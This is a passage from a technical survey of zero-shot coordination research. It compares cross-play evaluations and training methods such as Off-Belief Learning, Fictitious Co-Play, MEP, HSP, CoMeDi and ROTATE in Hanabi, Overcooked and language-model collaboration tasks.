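One way to avoid ties is to design an algorithm that can reach only one answer. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, do this by separating how an agent interprets the past from how it plans the future. The algorithm starts from a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random, and trains a new policy π₁. At every step, π₁ treats all earlier moves as if π₀ had made them, and expects π₁ to make all later moves. If h is what a player has seen so far and τ a full history that fits it, the value of the player's position is

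V(h) = Σ P(τ | h, π₀) V_π₁(τ),

with the sum running over all such histories. The first factor is the belief about the hidden past, and the second is the expected return if everyone follows π₁ from there on.

A random player's choice of move carries no information about what that player knows. So if π₀ is random, a Hanabi hint that a card is green means only that the card is green, and no private code can develop. Agents still learn to give useful hints because they expect their partner to act well on the literal content.

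A small signalling game illustrates the difference. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play agents use the light as a code, which earns 10 points with the partner they trained with but may lose 10 with a partner from another run. Off-Belief Learning agents remove the barrier and earn 5 points with partners from any run.

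Hu and colleagues proved that, in games where players take turns, the algorithm has exactly one solution for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the choice of actions. In a one-round matching game with simultaneous moves, the algorithm is the same as self-play and can end at either option. A designer can avoid this by putting the moves in an artificial order, but the resulting policy may depend on that order.

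The procedure can be repeated, with each level's policy serving as π₀ for the next. Level 2 then interprets a partner's moves as those of a sensible player who gives literal hints. In two-player Hanabi, level 1, which uses no conventions, scored 20.92 in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play, and level 4 scored 24.10 and 23.76.

### Why this seemed a fair test for people

In 2020, Hu and colleagues called cross-play a "cheap proxy" for play with people. They argued that if agents from two runs of one method cannot cooperate with each other, those agents are unlikely to cooperate with agents trained by a different method, let alone with people. Treutlein and colleagues add that independent training represents people reasoning independently about the same problem, and the shared algorithm represents their common general approach.

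The argument implies that good cross-play is necessary for success with people, but not that it is sufficient. In an encouraging early test, twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. But the self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in seed, while the Other-Play agent came from a group that averaged 22.07. A small difference in cross-play therefore accompanied a large difference with people, although the two cross-play figures come from groups whose agents varied in different ways.

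In 2021, Hu and colleagues tested the link with three outside partners. Rank Bot is an Other-Play agent that uses rank hints to tell its partner what to play, as Other-Play agents often do in Hanabi. Color Bot does roughly the same with colour hints, which the researchers rewarded early in its training. Clone Bot imitates human games recorded on an online board game site. The table also includes K-level reasoning, which starts from a random player and trains a chain of agents, each to play well with the one before.

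| Method | Cross-play | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that gains in cross-play carry over to human-like partners. This holds across the four levels of Off-Belief Learning, where scores in cross-play and with Clone Bot both rise from each level to the next, but not in the comparison between methods. K-level reasoning scores more than 4 points lower than Other-Play in cross-play but more than 4 points higher with Clone Bot.

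The Color Bot column shows how narrow the same-algorithm test can be. Nothing in Other-Play favours rank hints over colour hints in principle, but its runs nearly always converge on rank. Cross-play between those runs therefore looks good, but a small early push towards colour can produce a partner with whom the same agents score only 4.05. The score of 22.81 with Rank Bot doesn't test generality either, because Rank Bot is one of the five Other-Play agents.

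The same-algorithm test also leaves out every partner whose designer had other aims, including agents trained by ordinary self-play. It leaves out people too, since they do not run Other-Play or Off-Belief Learning and they bring conventions from elsewhere that the label-free assumption is meant to exclude.

### Partners from other algorithms

Competitions had already used a broader test. In 2018 and 2019, a Hanabi contest included a "mirror" track, in which agents played with copies of themselves, and a "mixed" track with other agents. The winning scores were 20.6 and 13.2. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, turned the idea of the mixed track into a general measure, inter-algorithm cross-play. Their score for an algorithm α is

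J_inter(α) = E[ J(π, π′) ], with π from α and π′ from any other algorithm in the pool.

Lucas and Allen call the older measure, in which both agents come from the same algorithm α, intra-algorithm cross-play. The new score is an average over a particular pool, so it can't be compared between experiments with different pools. A pool can also favour one family of methods. They therefore added a one-sided score, in which agents built for zero-shot coordination play only with agents from SAD and two simpler forms of self-play learning, none of which was built for zero-shot coordination.

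Their pool held 128 trained Hanabi agents from nine algorithms. Every agent played 2,500 games with every other, almost 41 million games in all. The table gives the scores for five of the nine algorithms.

| Method | Self-play | Same algorithm | Other algorithms | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD + extra task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD + extra task + Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
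| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD + extra task + Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Off-Belief Learning has the best score with partners from the same algorithm and the worst with partners from other algorithms. Lucas and Allen attribute this to all its runs reaching the same policy, which other agents have no reason to learn. Other-Play adds 4.4 points to the same-algorithm score of SAD with the extra task, but nothing to its score with other algorithms. When added to plain SAD, it raises the score with other algorithms from 7.3 to 12.2.

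Any-Play is Lucas and Allen's own training method. At the start of each game, one of the two training partners receives a random number, and both earn a bonus if the second can infer the number from how the first plays. The first agent learns many distinguishable styles, and the second, which becomes the ego agent, learns to work with all of them. Any-Play leads by about one point when paired with agents trained by other algorithms, and its score of 7.4 out of 25 with self-play agents is still poor.

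The published standard errors are small, at most 0.02, because so many games were played, but they don't account for the choice of partners. Of the 104 agents that came from earlier work, 74 used SAD and only five came from Off-Belief Learning, so another pool could give quite different averages. Lucas and Allen also report a correlation of 0.24 between same-algorithm and inter-algorithm scores, but with nine algorithms a value that small could easily be chance.

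### What it costs to adapt

Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, found the same weakness with different Hanabi partners. These partners came from two standard self-play methods, independent Q-learning and value decomposition networks, each trained with and without Other-Play. Off-Belief Learning agents scored 24 with one another but between 0 and 9 with these partners. In one set of agents, those trained by the two self-play methods without Other-Play scored about 20 together, so different algorithms can produce agents with compatible conventions.

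Nekoei and colleagues then let the ego agent go on learning with each new partner, whose policy stayed fixed. This is no longer zero-shot coordination, but it measures how far an agent is from a workable partnership. Their measure, adaptation regret, adds up the points lost along the way. Over T games with a partner, it is

R_T = T × C* − E[ C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T ],

where Cₜ is the score in game t and C* is the best score possible with that partner. They set C* to 25, the maximum in Hanabi, and averaged over the partners.

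For example, one agent might score 8, 14 and 20 in its first three games and stay at 20, while another scores 15 every time. After three games, the first has a regret of 75 − 42 = 33 and the second 75 − 45 = 30, so the agent that learns nothing is ahead. After six games, the regrets are 48 and 60, and the agent that learns is ahead. The ranking depends on how many games are counted because regret combines the starting score with the speed of learning. Nekoei and colleagues therefore also report the scores themselves at several points.

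None of the methods adapted quickly. Reaching a good score with a partner from another algorithm took on the order of a million games, which at ten minutes each would be 19 years of continuous play. With the most varied set of partners, the independent Q-learning agent and the Off-Belief Learning agent started level. The Q-learning agent was ahead after 20,000 games, but the Off-Belief Learning agent had overtaken it after 200,000. Training for zero-shot coordination therefore gave no early advantage in adapting, though the comparison used only one randomly chosen agent per method and five partners at a time.

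### Which claims survive

Separate runs of these algorithms do cooperate with one another, as claimed. In Hanabi, Other-Play mostly achieves this and Off-Belief Learning does so almost completely.

The wider claim, that such agents can cooperate with partners they have never met, does not hold in general. In practice, any test with "partners from anywhere" uses a particular pool, and the results depend on which one. Off-Belief Learning beats Other-Play by 24.2 to 22.1 when each plays with partners trained by its own algorithm and by 16.76 to 8.55 with Clone Bot, but loses by 5.2 to 13.1 in Lucas and Allen's pool. Literal hints suit partners who play somewhat like people but are of little use to an agent with private conventions.

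Low scores in the broader test also need careful interpretation. Nekoei and colleagues doubt that a single Hanabi algorithm could play well with every expert partner. Off-Belief Learning agents did badly in this test, scoring 5.2, but that score doesn't show how much better another agent could have done without knowing its partners in advance.

The narrow definition fits a deployment in which all the makers can agree on a learning algorithm but not on the behaviour it should produce. Car makers might conceivably agree on an algorithm, though they could then probably agree on some conventions too. The definition does not fit an assistant for the public or a robot that has to work beside older machines.

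Both measures remain in use, but the test partners in inter-algorithm cross-play can be fairly similar to the training partners and do not necessarily come from a different kind of algorithm. Ni and colleagues, who define the measure much as Lucas and Allen do, generated the training partners for their Overcooked experiments with random reward changes. The held-out partners were self-play agents that had also been trained with randomly altered rewards.

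### Language models from different developers

Language models are a newer case of the broader test, because their developers do not agree on a training algorithm and the models can be paired without further training. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, tested 32 models on a fully cooperative task in which two agents solve a maze by conversation. Each agent gets a map of the same 6 × 6 maze with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. Both agents must agree on each move. They can talk freely for up to 50 turns, and a third model then extracts the agreed route for checking. A score of 1 means they reached the goal, and partial progress earns a fraction.

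Each model first solved mazes alone, either with the full map or with both half-maps. It then worked with a copy of itself in 100 trials. Nearly all the models did worse with a copy than alone. In Hanabi, copies cooperate almost perfectly because they have trained together, whereas these models had not practised the maze with anyone. Two copies of Grok 3 got lost because one gave coordinates as row and column and the other read them as column and row. A model's score with its copy is therefore not an upper limit on its score with other partners.

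Davidson and colleagues ran at least 50 trials for each of several selected pairs of different models, and the results depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini averaged 0.77 when o3 began and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. The first speaker tended to set the format, and o3 partly imitated its partner's vaguer style. In a further experiment, a single opening message from o3 considerably improved the work of two weaker models, mainly because it set up a coordinate system. Conversation thus lets agents settle on a convention during the task, which Hanabi players can do only through their moves and a few hints.

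Some pairs of models from different developers were mismatched, much like agents from separate training runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. Flash-Lite also gained nothing from working with the stronger GPT-4.1, but performed well with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from its own family. Across a large sample of conversations, the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies than between different models, after adjusting for factors such as model strength. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, however, did well with partners from other developers. It scored higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash and with GPT-4.1 than either of those did with its own copy, though the differences were within the margin of error. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how well current ones cooperate.

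The Concordia contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, tested agents in mixed-motive situations, where players' interests partly conflict. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five kinds of social situation, including haggling over a price and organising collective action by workers. Contestants submitted only the program around a language model, such as its memory and how it prepares observations, so that nobody could win by paying for a stronger model. The agents therefore came from different developers, but the contest did not compare language models from different developers.

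The contestants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on held-out scenarios with unfamiliar co-players. In "visitor" mode, a single entrant joined a group in which the organisers' background agents were the majority, much as a new player joins an existing team in ad hoc teamwork. In "resident" mode, copies of the entrant were the majority and the background agents the minority. The background agents' behaviours included naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. The organisers ranked the entrants by Elo rating, and the top five then played one another to decide the winner.

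Smith and colleagues report that agents had moderate success in negotiation but serious difficulty persuading others or enforcing norms. Because the held-out scenarios changed the circumstances as well as the co-players, these failures cannot be attributed to unfamiliar partners alone. When interests conflict, an agent may also lose points because its partner chose not to cooperate, even if it understood that partner perfectly well.

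## How training algorithms produce the training partners

An ego agent learns only from the behaviour its training partners show it, so methods for zero-shot coordination differ mainly in how they produce those partners. *JaxAHT* distinguishes two-stage methods, which generate a fixed set of partners and then train the ego agent with them, from unified methods, which develop the partners and the ego agent together. Self-play, the simplest case, needs only the game and its reward. The agent's only partner is its current copy, so it cannot learn to work with conventions it has not adopted itself.

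### Why maximising return narrows a population

The narrowing begins inside each agent. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, describe how almost all actions are equally likely at the start of training, after which learning shifts probability towards the ones that brought more reward. The policy's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choices are, therefore falls. In a given state it is

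H(π) = − Σ π(a) log π(a),

with the sum running over the possible actions. An agent that always does the same thing has an entropy of 0, while one that picks at random among Overcooked's six actions has an entropy of log 6, or about 1.79.

In population play, agents learn by playing with one another in random pairs, but the group still ends up with one convention. Suppose a share q of the agents choose A in the matching game. An A-player then matches with probability q and a B-player with probability 1 − q, so once q passes one half, every B-player gains by switching to A. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) remark in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that population play produces agents not so different from those trained by self-play.

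Agents from separate runs are not under this pressure because they never train together, but each run still optimises for the highest self-play return. In the ten-lever game, for example, a thousand more runs would not produce a partner that chooses the lever worth 0.9.

### Seeds and old checkpoints

Strouse and colleagues' own method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), gets more variety out of self-play by also keeping agents that have not finished learning. It has four steps:

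1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, with the same algorithm but different seeds.
2. Save three versions ("checkpoints") of each: the untrained network, the agent when it earns half its final reward, and the finished agent.
3. Freeze all 96 versions, so that they learn nothing more.
4. Train a new agent, the ego agent, by pairing it in each game with a frozen partner picked at random.

The last step is to find the best common response to the whole collection of partners. The seeds supply different conventions, and the checkpoints supply different levels of skill without extra training. Because the partners cannot adapt, the ego agent must adapt to them.

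To find out which component mattered, Strouse and colleagues removed the old checkpoints, varied the design of the partners' neural networks, or did both. The table gives the average number of soups a pair delivered per 540-step game across five kitchens. The human proxy is a policy trained on records of human play.

| Test partner | FCP | No old checkpoints | Varied networks | Varied networks, no old checkpoints |
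|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| New self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

When old checkpoints are left out of FCP's training population, its score with the human proxy falls by more than half. Varying the partners' networks helps only when those checkpoints are missing. The bottom row, which shows scores with untrained partners, is weak evidence of generalisation because a third of FCP's training partners were also untrained networks. The human proxy is a better test, since none of the training partners came from human data.

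FCP can produce only partners whose behaviour appears while self-play agents are learning to achieve a high return. It would not produce a quick, skilful cook who insists on only washing up, for example, because such a cook is not an early version of a good self-play agent. Strouse and colleagues also warn that a complex game may need an unrealistically large population, and that the partners may be poor ones to train with if people have aims that the reward function leaves out.

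### Bonuses for varied behaviour

Zhao and colleagues put variety into the reward itself. Their method, Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), averages the policies of the n agents in the population,

π̄(a | s) = (1/n) Σ πᵢ(a | s),

and trains the agents to maximise

Σ over t of E[ R(sₜ, aₜ) + α H( π̄(· | sₜ) ) ],

where R is the task reward and α sets the weight of the entropy bonus. During training each agent plays with its own copy and receives R − α log π̄(a | s), so an action pays more if the population rarely takes it. If four agents out of five always turn left at some point and the fifth turns right, the bonus is 0.22α for turning left and 1.61α for turning right.

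This bonus, the entropy of the average policy, takes less computation than the measure it replaces, which adds the agents' average individual entropy to the average divergence between pairs of policies. The number of pairs grows with the square of the population size, and the divergence has no upper limit, which can destabilise training. Zhao and colleagues proved that the bonus never exceeds the original measure, so a high bonus guarantees a high value of that measure.

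Once the population is ready, the ego agent trains with it as in FCP, except that partners with which it scores badly are sampled more often. Under uniform sampling, the ego agent could raise its average score by specialising in the easy partners.

The weakness of the entropy bonus is that it rewards random play as well as differences between players. In the matching game, the average policy of one A-player and one B-player is to choose each option half the time, which has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. Two players who both choose at random have the same average policy and receive the same bonus. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, raising α from 0 to 0.04 raised the population's entropy from 0.988 to 1.791, practically the maximum for six actions, so the average policy was almost indistinguishable from random play. In Zhao and colleagues' video, agents trained with the bonus, at an unknown weight,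 were less synchronised and harder to predict than agents trained without it, and one of them put an onion down in an arbitrary spot.

Trajectory Diversity (TrajeDi), a method from the same year, corrects for noise. Its bonus is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) splits into two parts. If pᵢ is the probability distribution over whole courses of play under policy i, then

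JSD = H( average of the pᵢ ) − average of the H(pᵢ).

The first term grows as the population covers more courses of play, and the second takes away the randomness of each policy. The A-player and B-player get 0.69 − 0 = 0.69, while the two random players get 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. As *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) sets it out, TrajeDi trains the ego agent π along with its partners by maximising

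J(π, π) + α JSD(π₁, …, πₙ) + Σ [ J(π, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ) ].

Neither bonus accounts for whether a difference affects coordination. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) gives the example of two pairs of cooks who divide the work identically but walk different routes. Members of the two pairs could swap places without lowering their score, yet a measure based on actions or trajectories would rate the pairs as quite different. The paper also introduces a game in which two players each make a series of left-or-right choices without seeing the other's. Many compatible sequences lead to one rewarded outcome, and a single sequence, incompatible with all of those, leads to another. A method that rewarded differences in action probabilities usually produced only variants of the first convention. An ego agent could not have learned the second convention from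 such a population, even though the method had met its diversity target.

### Partners with their own preferences

People do not always try to maximise the score. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) models this as a game in which one player maximises the task reward and its partner maximises a hidden reward of its own. The method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), trains both players until neither can increase its own reward by changing only its own behaviour. Besides the game, HSP needs a range of possible hidden rewards as input. In the version that Wang and colleagues implemented for ZSC-Eval, these rewards are weights on events such as picking up a dish or putting an onion in a pot. A partner with a large positive weight on dishes and a negative one on onions will leave the onions to the other player, even when that is slow. Their implementation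 keeps half of the partners it generates and mixes them with MEP partners to train the ego agent.

HSP can therefore produce the skilled cook who only washes up. In theory, a suitable hidden reward can yield any human policy that is consistent and does not adapt. That excludes people who watch their partner and change their approach, such as the player who copies in the ten-round matching game. In practice the range is narrower, because HSP never generates preferences about events that the designer didn't list.

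### Partners chosen for incompatibility

Another group of methods measures difference by its effect on the score. If agents from two teams can swap partners without loss, the second team adds nothing new, whereas a large loss suggests that it has a different convention. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) introduced BRDiv, which trains each partner πₖ along with a best response to it, BRₖ. In the form that Jing and colleagues use, partner k minimises

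−2 J(own team) + 0.5 Σ J(πₖ, BRⱼ), with the sum running over all j other than k.

Each population has ten partners, so each partner has nine mismatched pairings. Scoring one point lower in each of them raises the partner's objective by 4.5, while scoring two points lower with its own team reduces it by only 4. As written, the formula therefore rewards a partner for cooperating somewhat worse with its own team if that makes it much less compatible with the others.

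LBRDiv, an extension of BRDiv, searches for a small set of partners that together require all the responses an ego agent needs. Both methods select against flexible partners. The copying player coordinates well with both A-players and B-players, so an objective that penalises compatibility tends to eliminate it, even though many people behave similarly.

A partner that scores low with strangers may be refusing to cooperate rather than following a different convention. Sarkar and colleagues describe how this happens in Overcooked. A cook begins by putting a plate in an odd place. Its trained partner picks the plate up, and the two then work normally. A stranger leaves the plate where it is, and the cook spends the rest of the game spoiling the work or doing nothing. This "handshake" takes the team only a few steps in self-play, but it makes the score with strangers collapse, even if everyone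 would otherwise have cooked in the same way. A training objective that rewards low scores with strangers therefore rewards sabotage as if it were a new convention. In Hanabi, agents trained to do badly with strangers played unplayable cards on purpose to end the game early.

Such partners are of little use in training because, once one starts to sabotage the game, the ego agent can't raise the score and so has nothing to learn. Real partners are also unlikely to behave this way.

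Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, tries to remove the incentive. It trains conventions one after another, and convention n minimises

−J(πₙ, πₙ) + α J(πₙ, π*) − β J_M(πₙ, π*),

where π* is the earlier convention with which the new one scores highest. J_M is the return in "mixed play". For a random number of steps, the program takes the players' moves from a mixture of self-play and play with π*. It then switches to self-play without notice, and only this second part counts. An agent may therefore find the plate untouched and still have its own copy for a partner, in which case sabotage would cost it reward.

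The idea was tested in a game with two players on a line of five positions. Both players must move at every step, and they score by landing on the same position. If either steps off the line, the game ends with a large penalty. The first convention favoured the right, so a useful second convention would work well with a hand-written player that favoured the left.

| Weight of mixed play (β) | With its own copy | With the first convention | Games in which a player steps off the line (with the first convention) | With the left-leaning player |
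|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

With no mixed play, the second convention looked the most different from the first, but this was partly because its players sabotaged games. It was also the worst partner for the left-leaning player. Too much mixed play left the two conventions too similar, and with β at 1 the players repeated the first convention's moves in 24% of games. The best setting here was 0.5, but a designer without a hand-written player to test against would have had less evidence for choosing it.

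In Hanabi, a different remedy called ADVERSITY reinterprets the hidden cards, much as Off-Belief Learning does, so that any sequence of moves an agent sees could have come from self-play. Sarkar and colleagues point out that this cannot work in a game like the original Overcooked, where both players see everything.

### Populations that grow during training

The methods so far mostly fix what the partners will be like before anyone knows what the ego agent finds difficult. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*, observed that when an agent trains on a fixed objective, its average score with its population can keep rising while it still fails with some members. To detect this, they draw an arrow from each agent to the partner with whom it scores highest. A good new agent should receive many arrows. When they applied this to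 MEP, average rewards kept improving, but after a while more agents did best with older partners than with the newest ones.

Their algorithm, COLE, adds one agent per generation. It plays every pair in the population and records the scores, then calculates a distribution φ that favours agents who cooperate badly with the rest. A new agent s then trains to maximise

E[ J(s, π′) ] + α J(s, s), with π′ picked from φ,

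and joins the population. The original version calculates φ with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a group. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, added a version that uses average scores instead. In both, every new member is trying to earn the task reward, so COLE is unlikely to produce a partner with unusual preferences or a deliberately inefficient habit.

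ROTATE, from Wang and colleagues at the University of Texas and elsewhere, finds the ego agent's weaknesses by looking for a partner π′ with high cooperative regret,

CR(π, π′) = J(BR(π′), π′) − J(π, π′),

which is the return the ego agent π misses by not being the best response. The ego agent then trains to reduce its regret with this partner and all earlier ones, and the cycle begins again.

Regret invites sabotage too, because a partner can raise it by lowering the second term. One countermeasure is to add λ times the best response's return to the partner's objective. Wang and colleagues prove that a partner who maximises this sum earns, with its best response, at least

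(λ R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1),

where R_max is the highest return any partner can achieve with its best response and R_min is the lowest that any partner can inflict on the ego agent. If these are 10 and 0, the guarantee is 5 for λ = 1 and 8 for λ = 4.

The guarantee covers only games that the best response plays from the start. A partner could pass the test by cooking perfectly in every situation its best response leads to, but ruin the game in all other situations and leave the ego agent with high regret. ROTATE therefore applies the objective from all states that come up in training, including those the ego agent reaches. However, ROTATE's partners act only on the current state, so they cannot remember what the ego agent did earlier and adapt to it.

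### Noise in the agent's own policy

E3T trains the ego agent with partners that mix the agent's own policy with a random one, so it needs no separate population. ZSC-Eval weighted the two policies equally. The ego agent learns to cope with a partner that often does something unhelpful, using a fraction of the computation needed to train dozens of agents.

Random errors do not produce a different convention. Suppose another team has a routine of ten moves that the ego agent never makes. A partner that copies the ego agent but acts at random half the time, choosing among six actions, makes each of those moves with probability 1/12, so it completes the routine about once in 62 billion attempts. In the matching game, a noisy copy of an A-player still chooses A three times in four, so the best response is still A.

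In ZSC-Eval's football task, where three attackers try to score against a defender and a goalkeeper, E3T reached 66% of the return that approximate best responses achieved with the same partners. Self-play reached 20%, and the population-based methods reached between 75% and 81%. Much of the improvement over self-play therefore came from noise, without a diverse population.

### More partners, little new behaviour

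If adding partners adds variety, a larger population should produce a better ego agent. Wang and colleagues tested this in Overcooked by training FCP, MEP, TrajeDi and HSP with populations of 12, 24 and 36, and COLE, which adds its partners one at a time, with 25, 50 and 75. Larger populations generally helped, but the effect was clear only in kitchens with several recipes, where there are more ways to cooperate. FCP did not improve when its population grew from 24 to 36, even though the larger runs also had 25% more training steps, and COLE did not improve from 50 to 75. Wang and colleagues attribute this to both methods lacking an explicit mechanism to make new partners different from existing ones.

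Simple probability explains why the gains from adding partners would level off. If a fifth of self-play runs end in a certain convention, 24 runs will almost certainly include it. If only one run in a hundred does, the chance of including it is 21% with 24 runs and 30% with 36. Additional partners mostly repeat common conventions, and a convention that self-play never reaches will be missing from a population of any size. Changing more than the seed may not help much either, since MEP populations with different seeds, settings and network designs also behaved alike.

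The benchmark also divided its test partners into experts and moderates at the median of their self-play scores. Relative to what a best response could earn, all the methods did worse with experts than with moderates, and enlarging the training population helped less with experts. Wang and colleagues suspect that the methods fail to generate enough different experts. FCP is consistent with this explanation, because only a third of its original 96 partners are fully trained. But the best response to an expert also earns more, so the methods are held to a higher standard, and the drop does not by itself show that training lacked expert partners.

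A population can also contain conventions that hardly anyone uses. Sarkar and colleagues trained an agent on eight CoMeDi conventions and checked which ones people's play resembled in the Coordination Ring kitchen. Of 25 people, 20 mostly followed the first convention, which came from ordinary self-play. Three mostly followed the eighth, and two the third. The other five were no one's main convention. However, everyone departed from their main convention at times, so an agent trained only on the first would have been unprepared for part of almost every game.

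### A comparison with equal computing budgets

Researchers usually introduce a new method with experiments in which it beats older ones, but these comparisons are hard to trust when the new method was tuned more carefully or given more computing time. The JaxAHT study of September 2026 controlled for both. For each method and task, it tried up to 140 combinations of settings (for FCP, all 90 available), chose the best using a separate set of partners, and then trained with five random seeds for a fixed number of game steps. The five tasks were two Overcooked kitchens, a small version of Hanabi, and two sizes of Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which players gather food together.

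No method was best on every task, but ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first on at least one. FCP and TrajeDi performed surprisingly well, given that their supposed weaknesses had motivated BRDiv and its successors. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons may have controlled computing time less strictly. Scores for a single method also varied widely with its settings, so a competing method could easily have seemed inferior only because it was under-tuned.

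COLE was often the weakest method, although in Li and colleagues' original experiments it had beaten self-play, FCP and MEP in all five kitchens when paired with a human proxy. It did best with test partners trained by independent reinforcement learning to maximise only the task reward, which suggests that its own population consists of similar agents. Choosing the least compatible members of a population as training partners is of limited use if they all come from the same narrow range.

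The methods that generate all their partners first also did notably worse on the larger foraging grid than on the smaller one, possibly because a fixed population covers less of a larger game. ROTATE and the other unified methods scored about the same on both grids.

The value of a training population also depends on how the ego agent learns from it. With populations from FCP and CoMeDi, *JaxAHT* compared a standard learner with two that build an explicit internal description of their partner. One of these two, MeLIBA, did much better than the standard learner in Overcooked, where cooks take on different jobs, but both did markedly worse than it in small Hanabi.

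The study leaves out MEP, HSP and E3T, so it does not test ZSC-Eval's finding that HSP most often came first. HSP had an advantage in ZSC-Eval because Wang and colleagues made their test partners in much the same way as HSP makes its training partners. *JaxAHT* has a milder version of the same problem because some of its test partners were made with CoMeDi, BRDiv and LBRDiv, three of the methods it compares.

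## Why agents fail with new partners: unfamiliar states and incompatible conventions

An agent can fail with a new partner for two reasons. The partner may lead it into a state it never met in training, where it does nothing useful even though it has the necessary skills. Or the state may be familiar, but the partner follows a different convention, so the response the agent learned is the wrong one. Gessler and colleagues call only the second case a "true coordination challenge". They also mention training runs that ended with a poor policy, which would do badly with any partner. Unfamiliar states and incompatible conventions both lower the cross-play score, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

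### The Button Game and the Cat-Dog game

Two small games separate the causes. One is the Cat-Dog game, a signalling game that Hu and colleagues used to explain Off-Belief Learning. Alice can tell Bob which animal she sees either by using a light, which loses no points, or by removing a barrier, which loses 5. Strangers' light codes agree half the time and conflict half the time, so using the light gains 10 points as often as it loses 10 and averages zero, while removing the barrier leaves them with 5 points.

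Gessler and colleagues changed this into the Button Game, in which strangers have nothing to agree on. Alice presses one of N buttons, numbered from 0, and one of 2N bulbs lights up in front of Bob. If she presses button a, the bulb is number

2a + b, where b is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog.

Button 3, for example, lights bulb 6 for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog. Whichever button Alice chooses, an even-numbered bulb means a cat and an odd-numbered bulb means a dog. Bob's guesses score as before.

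Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play. The agents succeeded with their own partners but failed with those from other pairs. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, so her Bob had learned only the bulbs that those buttons light. If there are ten buttons and each Alice settles on hers at random, a Bob from another run recognises the bulb one time in ten and otherwise guesses blindly, for an average of 1 point. The experiment also included a Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random. This Bob had seen every bulb and scored perfectly with every Alice.

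The same training would not help in the Cat-Dog game. If Alice uses the light at random, it carries no information about the animal, and if Bob practises with many Alices who use different codes, he sees the light on as often for cats as for dogs. Wider experience lets strangers earn the full 10 points in the Button Game, but in the Cat-Dog game they cannot count on more than 5. Bob fails in the Button Game because he has never seen the bulb before, whereas in the Cat-Dog game he misreads a light he has seen thousands of times.

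### Adding a stranger's states to self-play

Gessler and colleagues suspected that the original Overcooked was closer to the Button Game. They had played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues published. Even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, these agents failed when a person left plates on several counters. Some stood in a corner, and others kept putting down an onion and picking it up again, although they could perform every remaining step.

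To test the idea, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents per kitchen by ordinary self-play and ten more by a modified version:

1. Pair all ten agents with one another and record the games.
2. Save every tenth state in a common pool.
3. Continue training each agent by self-play, but start each game from a state picked at random from the pool.
4. Empty the pool and repeat, for ten rounds in all.

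Both groups trained for the same number of steps. Agents from different runs played together only in the recorded games and did not learn from them, so they could not develop a shared convention through joint play.

| Kitchen | Cross-play, ordinary | Cross-play, added states | SP-XP gap, ordinary | SP-XP gap, added states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 | 0 | 1 |
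| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 | 44 |

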